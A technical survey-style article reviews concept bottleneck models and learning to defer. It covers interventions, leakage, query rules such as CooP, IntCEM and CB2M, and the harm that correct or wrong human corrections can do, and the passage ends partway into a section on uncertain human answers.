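# Learning to Defer to Humans in Concept Bottleneck Models

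## Concept bottleneck models, interventions and learning to defer

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, properties that a person can name and check, from an input such as a photograph. It then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person who spots a wrong concept can correct it, which may change the answer. Learning to defer is a separate line of research that trains a model to answer some cases itself and hand over those on which a human expert is likely to do better. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas, both of which were already several years old. Its model, the Deferring CBM, can hand a single concept, or the final answer, to a person.

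### Answering by way of concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form. Researchers had used named attributes to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any such network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept. The idea spread quickly. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), covers two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

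In this example, the input x is a photograph of a song sparrow, a small brown bird with a striped chest. The concept predictor g turns the pixels into a list of values between 0 and 1. It might give 0.9 for "brown wings", 0.8 for "cone-shaped beak" and only 0.2 for "striped chest", because a twig throws a shadow across the bird. The task predictor f receives only these values. Brown wings, a cone-shaped beak and a plain chest fit a chipping sparrow, so the output f(g(x)) is "chipping sparrow". The final answer, here the species, is the task label.

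A birder looking at the same picture can set "striped chest" to 1. The task predictor then runs again on the updated list and outputs "song sparrow", with no retraining. Replacing a predicted concept value while the model is in use is called an intervention. The birder only needs to know what stripes look like, not which species the bird is. Koh and colleagues thought interventions would be most useful in tasks where concepts are easier to identify than the answer.

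The usual test bed is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers labeled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes. Each label came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by taking a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow pictures are labeled as having black wings, every crow picture gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that held for at least ten species, which left the 112 concepts now in common use.

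Because of the vote, a concept label in this version of CUB describes the species rather than the individual photograph. A song sparrow seen from behind is still labelled "striped chest", and a young bird is labelled with the majority markings for its species. Koh and colleagues acknowledged both exceptions. A model or person correctly reporting that no stripes are visible would be marked wrong.

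### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from photographs and their concept labels, while the task predictor learns separately from true concept values and species names. The two are combined only when the model is used. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first, and the task predictor then learns from its predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus a weighted concept loss, so the network can depart from the concept labels when that helps it identify the species.

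On CUB, the jointly trained model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network with no concept training got 17.5% wrong, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. It did not reduce accuracy on the paper's other task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The sequential and joint models had a root mean square error of 0.418 on a four-level severity scale, compared with 0.441 for the standard network.

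The models' ranking changes when someone corrects their predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this person with an oracle, a program that returns the true value of any concept. On the X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the other two without help, but better than both when the oracle supplied all ten concepts, because its task predictor had learned from true values.

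When Koh and colleagues jointly trained a model with very little weight on the concept loss, its internal "concepts" drifted away from the real ones, and replacing them with true values slightly raised the error. Task or concept accuracy before correction is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will respond to correction.

The bird experiments favoured interventions in several ways. Each query covered a whole group of concepts, so one answer about wing colour set "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours together. The oracle never erred, and every bird had the concept labels listed for its species. Koh and colleagues used CUB's visibility records to avoid confirming features that a picture did not show, but they still called the results optimistic.

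### Missing concepts and leakage

Song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows both have streaked chests. If no concept in the list distinguishes them, correcting concept values will not help, because the task predictor receives the same values for both. A concept set is complete when it is enough to determine the task label.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a completeness score for concepts used to explain already trained networks. The score is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the same difference for the full network. A score of 1 means that the concepts account for all of the network's accuracy. Leaving out a single concept can reduce the score to 0. For example, if each concept is a fair coin flip and the label is whether the number of heads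 is odd, the full set of flips determines the label, but removing any one flip leaves no information about it, so the score drops from 1 to 0.

Real concept sets usually fall between these two cases. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained concept bottleneck model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid version, whose task predictor also received 500 unlabelled values computed from the image, reached 73.3%.

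Even without a side channel, predicted concept values can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, which is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the data, trained a concept predictor on only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a task predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using those two values. The task predictor should have scored 50%, because both concepts were false for every image, but it scored 69%.

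This happens because the decimal values of the concept predictions carry extra information. A value of 0.03 rather than 0.01 for "is a four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance gives some information about the digit's shape. A task predictor trained on such values can learn to use this information. Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training here, so the task loss did not train the concept predictor to encode anything extra.

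Joint training encourages concept values to carry extra information about the label, and missing concepts strengthen this incentive. In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two. A network given the true values of those two predicted the label with an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its two concept values encoded much of the information about the third concept, and each predicted it with a score of about 0.75.

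Leakage threatens the two purposes of concepts, interpretability and intervention. Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that more leakage hides more of the model's reasoning from human overseers. Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that leakage undermines interventions, because overwriting a concept's value also changes any other information the value carried. If the 0.2 for "striped chest" also carried some information about the bird's tail length, a birder who replaces it with 1 erases that information. Independent training largely avoids this problem because the task predictor isn't trained on predicted concept values, so it can't learn to use the extra information in them. Pugnana and colleagues chose independent training for their main experiments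 partly for that reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that all leakage is bad. He argues that a model without leakage must be inaccurate when concepts are missing, and that leakage does no harm if the extra information is kept separate from the values that a person overwrites. His remedy is to add a training term that penalises errors the model makes after every concept is set to its true value. With this term, the hybrid model above kept its 73.3% and also improved with interventions.

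A few months later Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested that remedy in the more likely case where a person corrects a few concepts and stops. They trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, always with true values. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty on individual corrections that do harm cut that share to 51.4%. The worst rise in loss was small, averaging 0.0054 without the added penalty and 0.0004 with it. Still, correcting a concept to its true value can make the final prediction worse, and this risk grew as the concept set became less complete.

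### What an ordinary intervention takes for granted

The standard experiment assumes a person who is available whenever the model runs, knows when to step in, and is right. Pugnana and colleagues object to all three assumptions because expert time costs money, and experts make mistakes, have narrow specialities and may not know their own weaknesses.

Koh and colleagues' experiments could not test the middle assumption, that people notice which concept values are wrong, because the oracle went through the concepts in a fixed order on the X-rays and a random order on the birds. Testing whether people find the wrong values unaided requires user studies. The assumption that the corrections are right was also shakier than the word "oracle" suggests, since most of the "true" concept values for the X-rays came from one radiologist's reading.

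Learning to defer assumes that the person can be wrong, and it lets the model, rather than the person, decide when the person steps in. The person must still be available, though the method can penalize each request for help.

### Why doubt alone is a poor reason to ask

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer as an extension of rejection learning, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In rejection learning, a model makes no prediction when its confidence is too low, and it incurs a fixed penalty each time. The penalty does not depend on what happens to the case afterwards. In a hospital or a court, somebody then has to decide the case, and Madras and colleagues wanted to account for that person's strengths and weaknesses.

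The system consists of a model m, an expert h and a selector s. The model predicts a label for each input. The expert, whom training cannot change, can also label the input and may have information that the model lacks. The selector uses the input to choose between them. If s = 0, the system keeps the model's prediction, and if s = 1, it defers to the expert, whose answer is final. Training requires the expert's own answers as well as the correct labels.

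The natural thing to minimise is the number of mistakes the team makes. Write I(…) for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The zero-one loss for a case with correct label y is then

I(s = 0) · I(m ≠ y) + I(s = 1) · I(h ≠ y).

The left-hand term counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the right-hand term counts the expert's mistakes on the cases they receive. The right-hand term can also include a deferral cost λ for the expert's time. Researchers report coverage, the share of predictions the model makes itself, alongside the error rate. A team that reaches 99% accuracy at 5% coverage relies on the expert for 95% of its predictions. A Deferring CBM has separate coverage figures for concepts and for the task label.

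Madras and colleagues use a skin cancer example to argue against deferring based on the model's confidence alone. A model that has learned it is bad at recognising melanoma without pigment passes such cases to a doctor, but the doctor might be even worse at them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using 100 cases of each kind and a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. The threshold rule defers whenever confidence is below 70%, and the comparison rule defers whenever the doctor is more likely to be right.

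| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Who decides under the threshold rule | Who decides under the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 60 | 50 | doctor | model |
| Lesions the doctor knows well | 80 | 95 | model | doctor |
| Routine lesions | 95 | 85 | model | model |
| **Mistakes in all 300 cases** | **65** | **70** | **75** | **50** |

Both rules send the doctor 100 cases, so both have a coverage of two thirds. The threshold rule sends the doctor cases where deferring does harm, and the team does worse than either member alone. Raising the threshold to 90% would help somewhat, reducing the mistakes to 60, but it would double the doctor's workload.

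Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning and learning to defer have the same objective when the expert's loss is the same on every case, so the decision to defer then depends only on the model's confidence. An oracle is such an expert because it is always right. Experiments that simulate interventions with an oracle therefore cannot show any benefit from modelling where the expert makes mistakes.

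One way to fix the threshold rule is to estimate both the model's confidence and the expert's, then use the prediction with the higher confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, agree that this works in principle but object that the model's training ignores the expert. Suppose the data contain two groups of cases, the expert handles the larger group perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and may fit neither. If the model and the selector are trained together, the model can fit the smaller group well while the selector defers the larger group to the expert.

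In 200 simulated trials of this kind, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method beat the two-confidences method by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when they set it to ignore the cases the expert got right. Otherwise the two methods tied. On photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who knew five of the kinds and guessed at the rest, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% for the two-confidences method. Part of that advantage came from training one network instead of two.

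*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a drawback of specialising with the example of fraud analysts who become temporarily unavailable. A model that has learned to leave the hard cases to the analysts can't usefully decide those cases in their place or advise on them.

### Making "defer" one more answer

Neural networks cannot be trained directly on the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. Training makes small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss, but the count stays flat under small adjustments and then jumps. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) explains that deferral losses in general are computationally hard to minimise directly for most kinds of model because they, too, are neither continuous nor differentiable. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate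 loss, a smooth function used in place of the count.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. A classifier for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, the last of which means "defer". The network converts its raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1, as classifiers ordinarily do, and the largest share wins. Write p(y) for the share on the correct label and p(defer) for the share on deferral. The loss for one training case is

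−log p(y) − I(h = y) · log p(defer).

If the expert got this case wrong, the right-hand term is zero and the loss reduces to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, which is lower when the correct label has a larger share. If the expert got it right, a larger share for "defer" also lowers the loss, but both shares come from the same total.

Over many similar cases, the surrogate loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to how often each answer would have been right. Minimizing it therefore reproduces the comparison rule, which doesn't have to be programmed in. If the model's best guess is correct for 60% of the unpigmented melanomas in the table and the doctor is correct for 50%, the best guess gets 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40 and "defer" gets 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the model answers. For the lesions the doctor knows well, the best guess gets 0.80 / 1.95 = 0.41 and "defer"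 gets 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49, so the model defers.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this holds in general. The best possible team defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable label, and otherwise predicts that label. The minimiser of their surrogate does the same. This makes the surrogate consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises the error count it replaces. In the same object-recognition experiments, a network trained with an inconsistent loss in the style of Madras and colleagues learned never to defer, because its own training loss kept shrinking towards zero while the expert's did not change. The Deferring CBM uses the consistent surrogate, summing one such loss for each concept and one for the task label.

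Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the proof assumes a search over all possible functions. Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, point out that the definition ignores the kind of model being used. This limitation matters for simple models. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied linear models that can defer to a human. They showed that finding the best human-model team of this kind is computationally hard and that existing methods failed to find it.

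They looked to a different guarantee, which applies within a chosen kind of model. If some model and selector of that kind would make no mistakes together with the expert, minimising the surrogate must find a team that makes none. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, then proved that a single loss can carry both guarantees. The newer guarantee still applies only when a perfect team is possible, which is rare when a model is paired with a fallible birder or radiologist.

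## Models that choose which concepts to ask about, assuming correct answers

Learning to defer requires a record of an expert's answers on past cases, including mistakes. Between 2022 and 2024, three teams built concept bottleneck models that guide human review without such a record, because they assumed every answer was correct. The remaining decisions are whether a case needs a person and which of its concepts the person should look at.

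### Scoring the next question

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the oracle supplied concepts in an order that did not depend on the image. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) replaced this order with Cooperative Prediction (CooP), a rule that picks the next concept separately for each image. CooP works with an already trained concept bottleneck model, requires no retraining, and has only a few weights to tune.

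Before CooP, Branson and colleagues built a system in 2010 that asked people questions about bird photographs. Their method assumed that once the species is known, the photograph gives no further information about the concepts. CooP does not need this assumption because its concept predictor predicts the concepts from each photograph.

CooP gives a score to every concept that the person has not yet answered:

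score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted value. Measured in bits, it is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the model gives the concept a 50% chance. Influence is how much the answer should change, on average, the probability of the model's current best guess. Cost is the price of obtaining the answer. Chauhan and colleagues rescaled the terms to a common range and tuned the weights α, β and γ on held-out data.

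The table shows the scores of three concepts for the shaded song sparrow, which the model wrongly predicts is a chipping sparrow, assigning that class a probability of 0.60. The numbers are invented, and all three weights are 1.

| Concept | Predicted value | Uncertainty | "Chipping sparrow" if absent | "Chipping sparrow" if present | Influence (rescaled) | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
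| Striped chest | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.82** |
| Brown wings | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

The model predicts a 20% chance that the bird has stripes. A "yes" would cut the probability of "chipping sparrow" to 0.04, and a "no" would raise it to 0.84. The expected probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.68, which is 0.08 away from the current 0.60. The same calculation gives a change of 0.02 for the beak and 0.01 for the wings. If the largest change in the tuning data was 0.10, dividing by it rescales the three changes to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

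Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether CooP should ask about the chest or the beak. If every answer cost 0.1, CooP would choose the chest because of its greater influence, giving it a score of 1.42, and the birder's answer would correct the species prediction. But the table gives the chest a cost of 0.8, as if only a specialist could identify it in the shade, so CooP asks about the beak. The answer confirms the beak prediction, and the species prediction stays wrong. CooP then reruns the task predictor, rescores the remaining concepts and repeats until the top-scoring concept no longer fits the budget for that image.

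The influence term can understate how much an answer matters. A "yes" on the chest would lower the probability of the current guess by 0.56, but the raw influence is only 0.08, because the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall partly cancel before the rule takes the absolute value. If the probability changed linearly with the concept's value, they would cancel exactly and the influence would be zero. The uncertainty term partly compensates for this. On the CUB birds, each term alone beat the best fixed order, and combining them worked better still.

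Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, the knee X-rays and CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. They used dataset labels in place of a person's answers. With five answers per image, they report a gain of 5–10% over competing methods in the abstract and 20–25% over asking in any fixed order in the results. Skyline, a program that used the correct label to pick the most helpful concept at each step, did noticeably better than CooP on all three datasets.

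For the chest X-rays, domain experts set the cost of each answer. Very easy concepts cost 1, moderately difficult ones 3 and very difficult ones 10, since almost anyone can spot a fracture but some other findings need a radiologist. CooP was more accurate for the same total cost when it took these costs into account. Unlike the deferral cost λ, γ weighs cost against uncertainty and influence rather than prediction errors, so the score cannot show whether a question is worth asking at all. CooP always asks about the top-scoring concept, even when every score is negative, and continues until the budget runs out.

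One of their illustrations shows how much the experiment depended on perfect answers. For one bird, CooP asked about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Asking makes sense when the model cannot detect these features, but a person looking at the same photograph may not see them either. The experiment could still supply answers because CUB's concept labels describe the species. A real birder might guess, and a wrong guess would overwrite the predicted value and affect every later question, because CooP treats each answer as correct and never asks about that concept again.

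### What an answer costs

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of choosing which concept to correct next. On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when correcting the most uncertain concepts first. This is compatible with the argument that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a human, because the corrections in this study were always right.

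On SkinCon, a set of skin disease photographs with 22 usable concepts, a different rule did best. For each concept, it measures how much the full list of answer probabilities shifts when the concept is set to absent and when it is set to present, then averages the two shifts, weighted by how likely each value is. The shifts are never negative, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel as they do in CooP. Its lead over asking in random order was smaller than on the bird dataset.

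This rule needs more computation. With k concepts it runs the task predictor 2k + 2 times, or 226 times for the 112 CUB concepts, whereas the uncertainty rule runs it once. Shin and colleagues found that one run took about 0.03 milliseconds, so 226 runs take about 7 milliseconds. The crowdworkers who labelled CUB took about 0.7 seconds per concept, a hundred times as long, so avoiding one human answer saves far more time than avoiding the extra computation. Shin and colleagues also found that the rule tended to start with the concepts that took people longest to label. Most of these experiments count answers rather than labelling time, which understates the human effort such a rule requires, although in this case the rule kept its advantage over random order when time was counted.

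Corrections also helped more when a whole batch of images shared one budget than when each image got the same number. With a shared budget, hard images can get more corrections and easy ones none, which is a first step towards deciding which cases need a person.

No rule for choosing concepts performed best in every setting. On CUB, choosing the concept expected to leave the least uncertainty about the species did worse than random order when the model was trained sequentially or jointly. Choosing the concept with the most uncertain prediction became less effective on very noisy synthetic data. Shin and colleagues suspect that when a concept predictor is wrong most of the time, its uncertainty no longer indicates which concepts to ask about.

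### Training with simulated answers

CooP and the rules from Shin and colleagues all query a model trained without corrections. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argued that this is why some models respond badly to corrections, and included corrections in the training of their intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM).

It extends the earlier concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", instead of a single value. If the model gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.2, the task predictor receives a blend of 20% of the "present" list and 80% of the "absent" list. An intervention sets the blend to 100% of one list. The network computes both lists from the image, so they can carry information that no named concept covers, and this information remains after an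 intervention.

Each IntCEM training step simulates a short session with an expert. The program first sets about a quarter of the concept groups, chosen at random, to their true values. It then draws T, the number of further corrections, which is at most two early in training and at most six later. For each of these T corrections, a small network called the query policy takes as input the current concept representations and the list of concepts already corrected, and picks the next concept to correct. The program then sets that concept to its true value.

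The model pays for mistakes at both ends of the session:

task loss = (loss before + 1.1^T · loss after) / (1 + 1.1^T)

After six corrections, the factor 1.1^T is about 1.8, so the loss penalizes a wrong species prediction at the end nearly twice as heavily as one at the start. This encourages the network to make good use of the answers. Another term trains it to predict the concepts.

The query policy learns to imitate the Skyline choice from Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, which is the remaining concept whose true value most raises the probability of the correct species. The program can find this concept during training because the correct species and all the concept values are available. The training loss penalises the policy for giving that concept a low probability. After training, the policy has to choose without knowing the species. CooP instead looks for concepts that will move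 the current best guess, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that this movement need not be towards the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of CUB species identified correctly after the simulated expert had supplied 7 of the 28 concept groups.

| Model | Random order | CooP | Learned policy | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 84.1 | 89.1 | – | 95.3 |
| IntCEM | 88.5 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 99.8 |

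Training for interventions helped under every rule. The learned policy itself added little, since CooP did slightly better on the same model. The policy took about 40% less time per question than CooP, but that saving is tiny compared with the time a person needs to answer.

On most tasks, simulated sessions also worked about as well when the training program picked the concepts at random, so the benefit came from training with corrections, whichever concepts they covered. With a quarter of the groups corrected in random order, the accuracies of IntCEMs trained with and without the learned policy were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, a face-recognition task, the learned policy raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.3%.

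Without help, IntCEM was slightly less accurate than the CEM on the bird dataset, at 78.0% compared with 79.0%. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues put more weight on imitating Skyline, unaided accuracy fell further, to 76.2%, and the concept predictions also got worse. They suggest that training a model with help available puts less pressure on it to be accurate without help. Leitão and colleagues worry about this kind of specialisation because the expert may be unavailable.

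Like CooP, IntCEM chooses which concept to ask about and leaves the number of questions to its users. It treats all answers as equally hard to obtain. IntCEM is more vulnerable to wrong answers than earlier models because every simulated answer in training was correct, and the network learned to rely on them. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong values, a handful made accuracy drop sharply, and the drop was worse when the learned policy chose the concepts.

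### Remembering mistakes and corrections

CooP and IntCEM use each answer only for the current image. If the same shadow falls on the next sparrow, the birder has to correct the same concept again. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) added two memories to an independently trained concept bottleneck model and called the result a concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M).

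The first memory stores encodings of past mistakes. An encoding is the list of numbers that the concept predictor computes from an image just before its final layer. The memory includes only cases with both a wrong final answer and many wrong concepts, because correcting concepts cannot repair an error in the task predictor. The system flags a new image for a person if enough stored encodings lie within a set radius of the new image's encoding.

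The second memory links each stored mistake to a person's correction. If a new image falls within the radius of any stored mistake, the system automatically applies the correction for the nearest stored mistake. Steinmann and colleagues chose the largest radius at which the reused corrections did not lower accuracy on the training images.

CB2M therefore decides when to ask, which neither CooP nor IntCEM does. It has no rule of its own for choosing which concept to ask about, so Steinmann and colleagues used the one that had done best on SkinCon. On flagged bird images, correcting the first 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and corrections beyond the 19th added almost nothing.

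Wrong answers can also be flagged using the model's confidence in its final answer instead of a memory of earlier mistakes. On ordinary CUB images the two methods performed almost equally, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.848 for the memory and 0.837 for confidence. Steinmann and colleagues then trained a model on bird images with a small coloured patch in one corner, a different colour for each species, and removed the patches for the test. Both methods had a few patch-free images to learn from. The score for confidence dropped to 0.774, while the score for the memory was almost unchanged at 0.851. A model that has learned a false cue can be confidently wrong, and a record of earlier mistakes helps to catch these errors. On a set of handwritten digits with very few nines in training, confidence did slightly better than the memory, at 0.907 compared with 0.887.

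Correcting the flagged birds achieved 75.5% of the improvement possible from corrections on the whole test set, compared with 70.1% for flagging by confidence and 34.3% for flagging at random.

The results for reusing corrections are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. On the digit tasks, the digit is the concept, and the model must predict whether it is odd or even.

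| Test set | Original model | With reused corrections | Model retrained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, distorted images | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits with a misleading colour cue | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

Memory improved on the original model every time, but a short round of extra training on the same data did better on two of the three datasets. Steinmann and colleagues reply that retraining a large model after every batch of corrections takes a lot of computation. The bird test was also easy, because they filled the memory with corrections for the original test photographs and then tested it on blurred, recoloured and noisy versions of the same photographs. It shows that the memory can recognise a picture it has stored, but doesn't test whether a correction for one song sparrow carries over to another.

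The digit experiments are better evidence because their corrections came from different images. In a harder case, Steinmann and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model got 51.0% right, no better than guessing, and reusing corrections raised its accuracy to 57.3%.

A wrong answer has the longest-lasting effect in CB2M, because the system not only applies it to the current image but also stores it in memory and reuses it for every similar image. Steinmann and colleagues assumed correct feedback but recognized this risk, chiefly from malicious users. They note that someone can inspect the memory and delete a bad entry, which is much harder once a correction has been trained into the network's weights.

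### When a correct answer does harm

All three systems aim to make the best use of correct answers. But as early as 2022, Skyline sometimes lost accuracy when it added a true concept value, even though it had the correct label to guide it. Chauhan and colleagues attributed this to its step-by-step search and to concepts that were rare in the training data.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues traced several failures to the way researchers prepare the data. They intervened on bird images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. This should have changed nothing, but the species error rose more than sevenfold. The cause was a common convention of writing 0 for any concept that the annotator could not see. If a black tern's wings are out of view, the convention sets "black wings" to 0, which counts as evidence against a black tern. They advise against intervening on concepts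 that are not visible.

The majority vote within each species causes a different failure. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on the voted labels identifies a black tern with white underparts correctly only if the concept is set to "black", so a birder who truthfully reports white can make a correct prediction wrong. But when Shin and colleagues trained on each photograph's own labels instead, corrections no longer reduced the error, even when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first.

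On SkinCon, supplying true concept values raised the average error of every model trained sequentially or jointly, whichever rule chose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspected that the causes were leakage and a concept list too short for the task.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 looked more closely at what an intervention does inside the network. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the intervention policy, which selects the concept, from the intervention strategy, which determines the number that replaces the prediction. CooP and its successors are policies. The strategy seems trivial when the bottleneck holds values between 0 and 1, but many models pass on raw scores that can be any number, so a certain "yes" would correspond to infinity. The usual workaround is to replace the prediction with the 95th percentile of the model's own scores if the concept is present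 and the 5th percentile if it is absent.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains why no such number is quite right. In the extreme case of leakage, a single score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept, so knowing that the chest is striped doesn't determine what the score should be.

That paper limits leakage by adding a penalty during training. A small extra component predicts each score from the true concept value alone, and the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Anything in the score that the concept does not explain raises the penalty, so training pushes the network to drop it. For yes-or-no concepts, the target scores are 3 and −3, and an intervention sets the score to one of these instead of a percentile. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) used related penalties, and accuracy on its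 tests rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 is a cruder way to limit leakage, but models trained this way started with much lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections.

Leakage does most harm when images differ from those in training. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured more leakage in IntCEM than in the CEM on four of five tasks. They suggested that it might be healthy, since the extra information survives an intervention and helps the task predictor. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested such models on changed images, for instance by scattering random black and white pixels over them. A person can still recognise the concepts through light noise and correct them. But even after the simulated expert had corrected every concept, the CEM was far less accurate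 on noisy images than on clean ones.

The feature that helps on clean images also causes this problem. An intervention on a CEM chooses between the "present" and "absent" lists, but the network computed both lists from the noisy image. The task predictor therefore receives distorted numbers even though the expert's answer is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A plain concept bottleneck model avoids it because each intervention replaces the concept's value with a constant such as 1. Once every concept is corrected, the task predictor receives nothing from the image, so accuracy is the same on noisy and clean images. For the same reason, accuracy is low when the concept set is incomplete.

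A proposed minimum standard, bounded intervenability, requires a model that has the expert's answers and the image to be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the answers alone, however strange the image is. On noisy images, the earlier models that let extra information bypass the concepts often fell short of this standard.

Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of lists that is the same for every image, and adds an image-specific part whose weight is 1 minus the entropy of the concept prediction. The model keeps about 92% of the image-specific part at a predicted value of 0.99, 28% at 0.2, and none at 0.5. Noisy images tend to produce uncertain predictions, so the model uses less of the image-specific part when it is least reliable. Training also requires the model to find the right answer from the constant lists and true concept values alone, so that it can work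 without the image-specific part.

On clean images, MixCEM responded to corrections at least as well as IntCEM. On noisy images, it was the only model with an image-specific channel that usually met the standard. The largest gain came on a set of animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, where its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's and 41% better than IntCEM's. Without corrections, noise still sharply reduced its accuracy. With a quarter of the CUB concepts, it identified 74.5% of clean images correctly, but only 29.7% when noise affected 5% of the pixels, compared with 24.1% for the CEM.

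*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) uses another way to limit how much information from the image bypasses the concepts. Its model holds a small set of formulas that compute the answer from the concepts, and uses the image to select among them. Apart from its effect on the concepts, a distorted image can change the answer only by leading the model to select the wrong formula.

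Corrections can have little effect even when a model uses constant concept representations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a model whose constants for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for concepts it could not detect, so correcting those concepts barely changed its prediction. With MixCEM, when noise makes a concept unreadable to the person as well, nobody can correct it, and the distorted information may still reach the task predictor.

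## What happens when the corrections are wrong

CooP, IntCEM and CB2M all treat a person's answer as correct. But a birder looking at a closed wing may be unsure of its shape, or confidently wrong about it. The labels used to teach a model its concepts can contain the same mistakes.

### Answers that come with doubt

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker et al., 2023) lets people answer with a probability. A birder who thinks a bird's chest is probably striped can set the concept to 0.7 instead of 1. The task predictor accepts any value between 0 and 1, so the model needs no changes. However, most models learn from concept labels that are all 0 or 1, and may handle a 0.7 badly.

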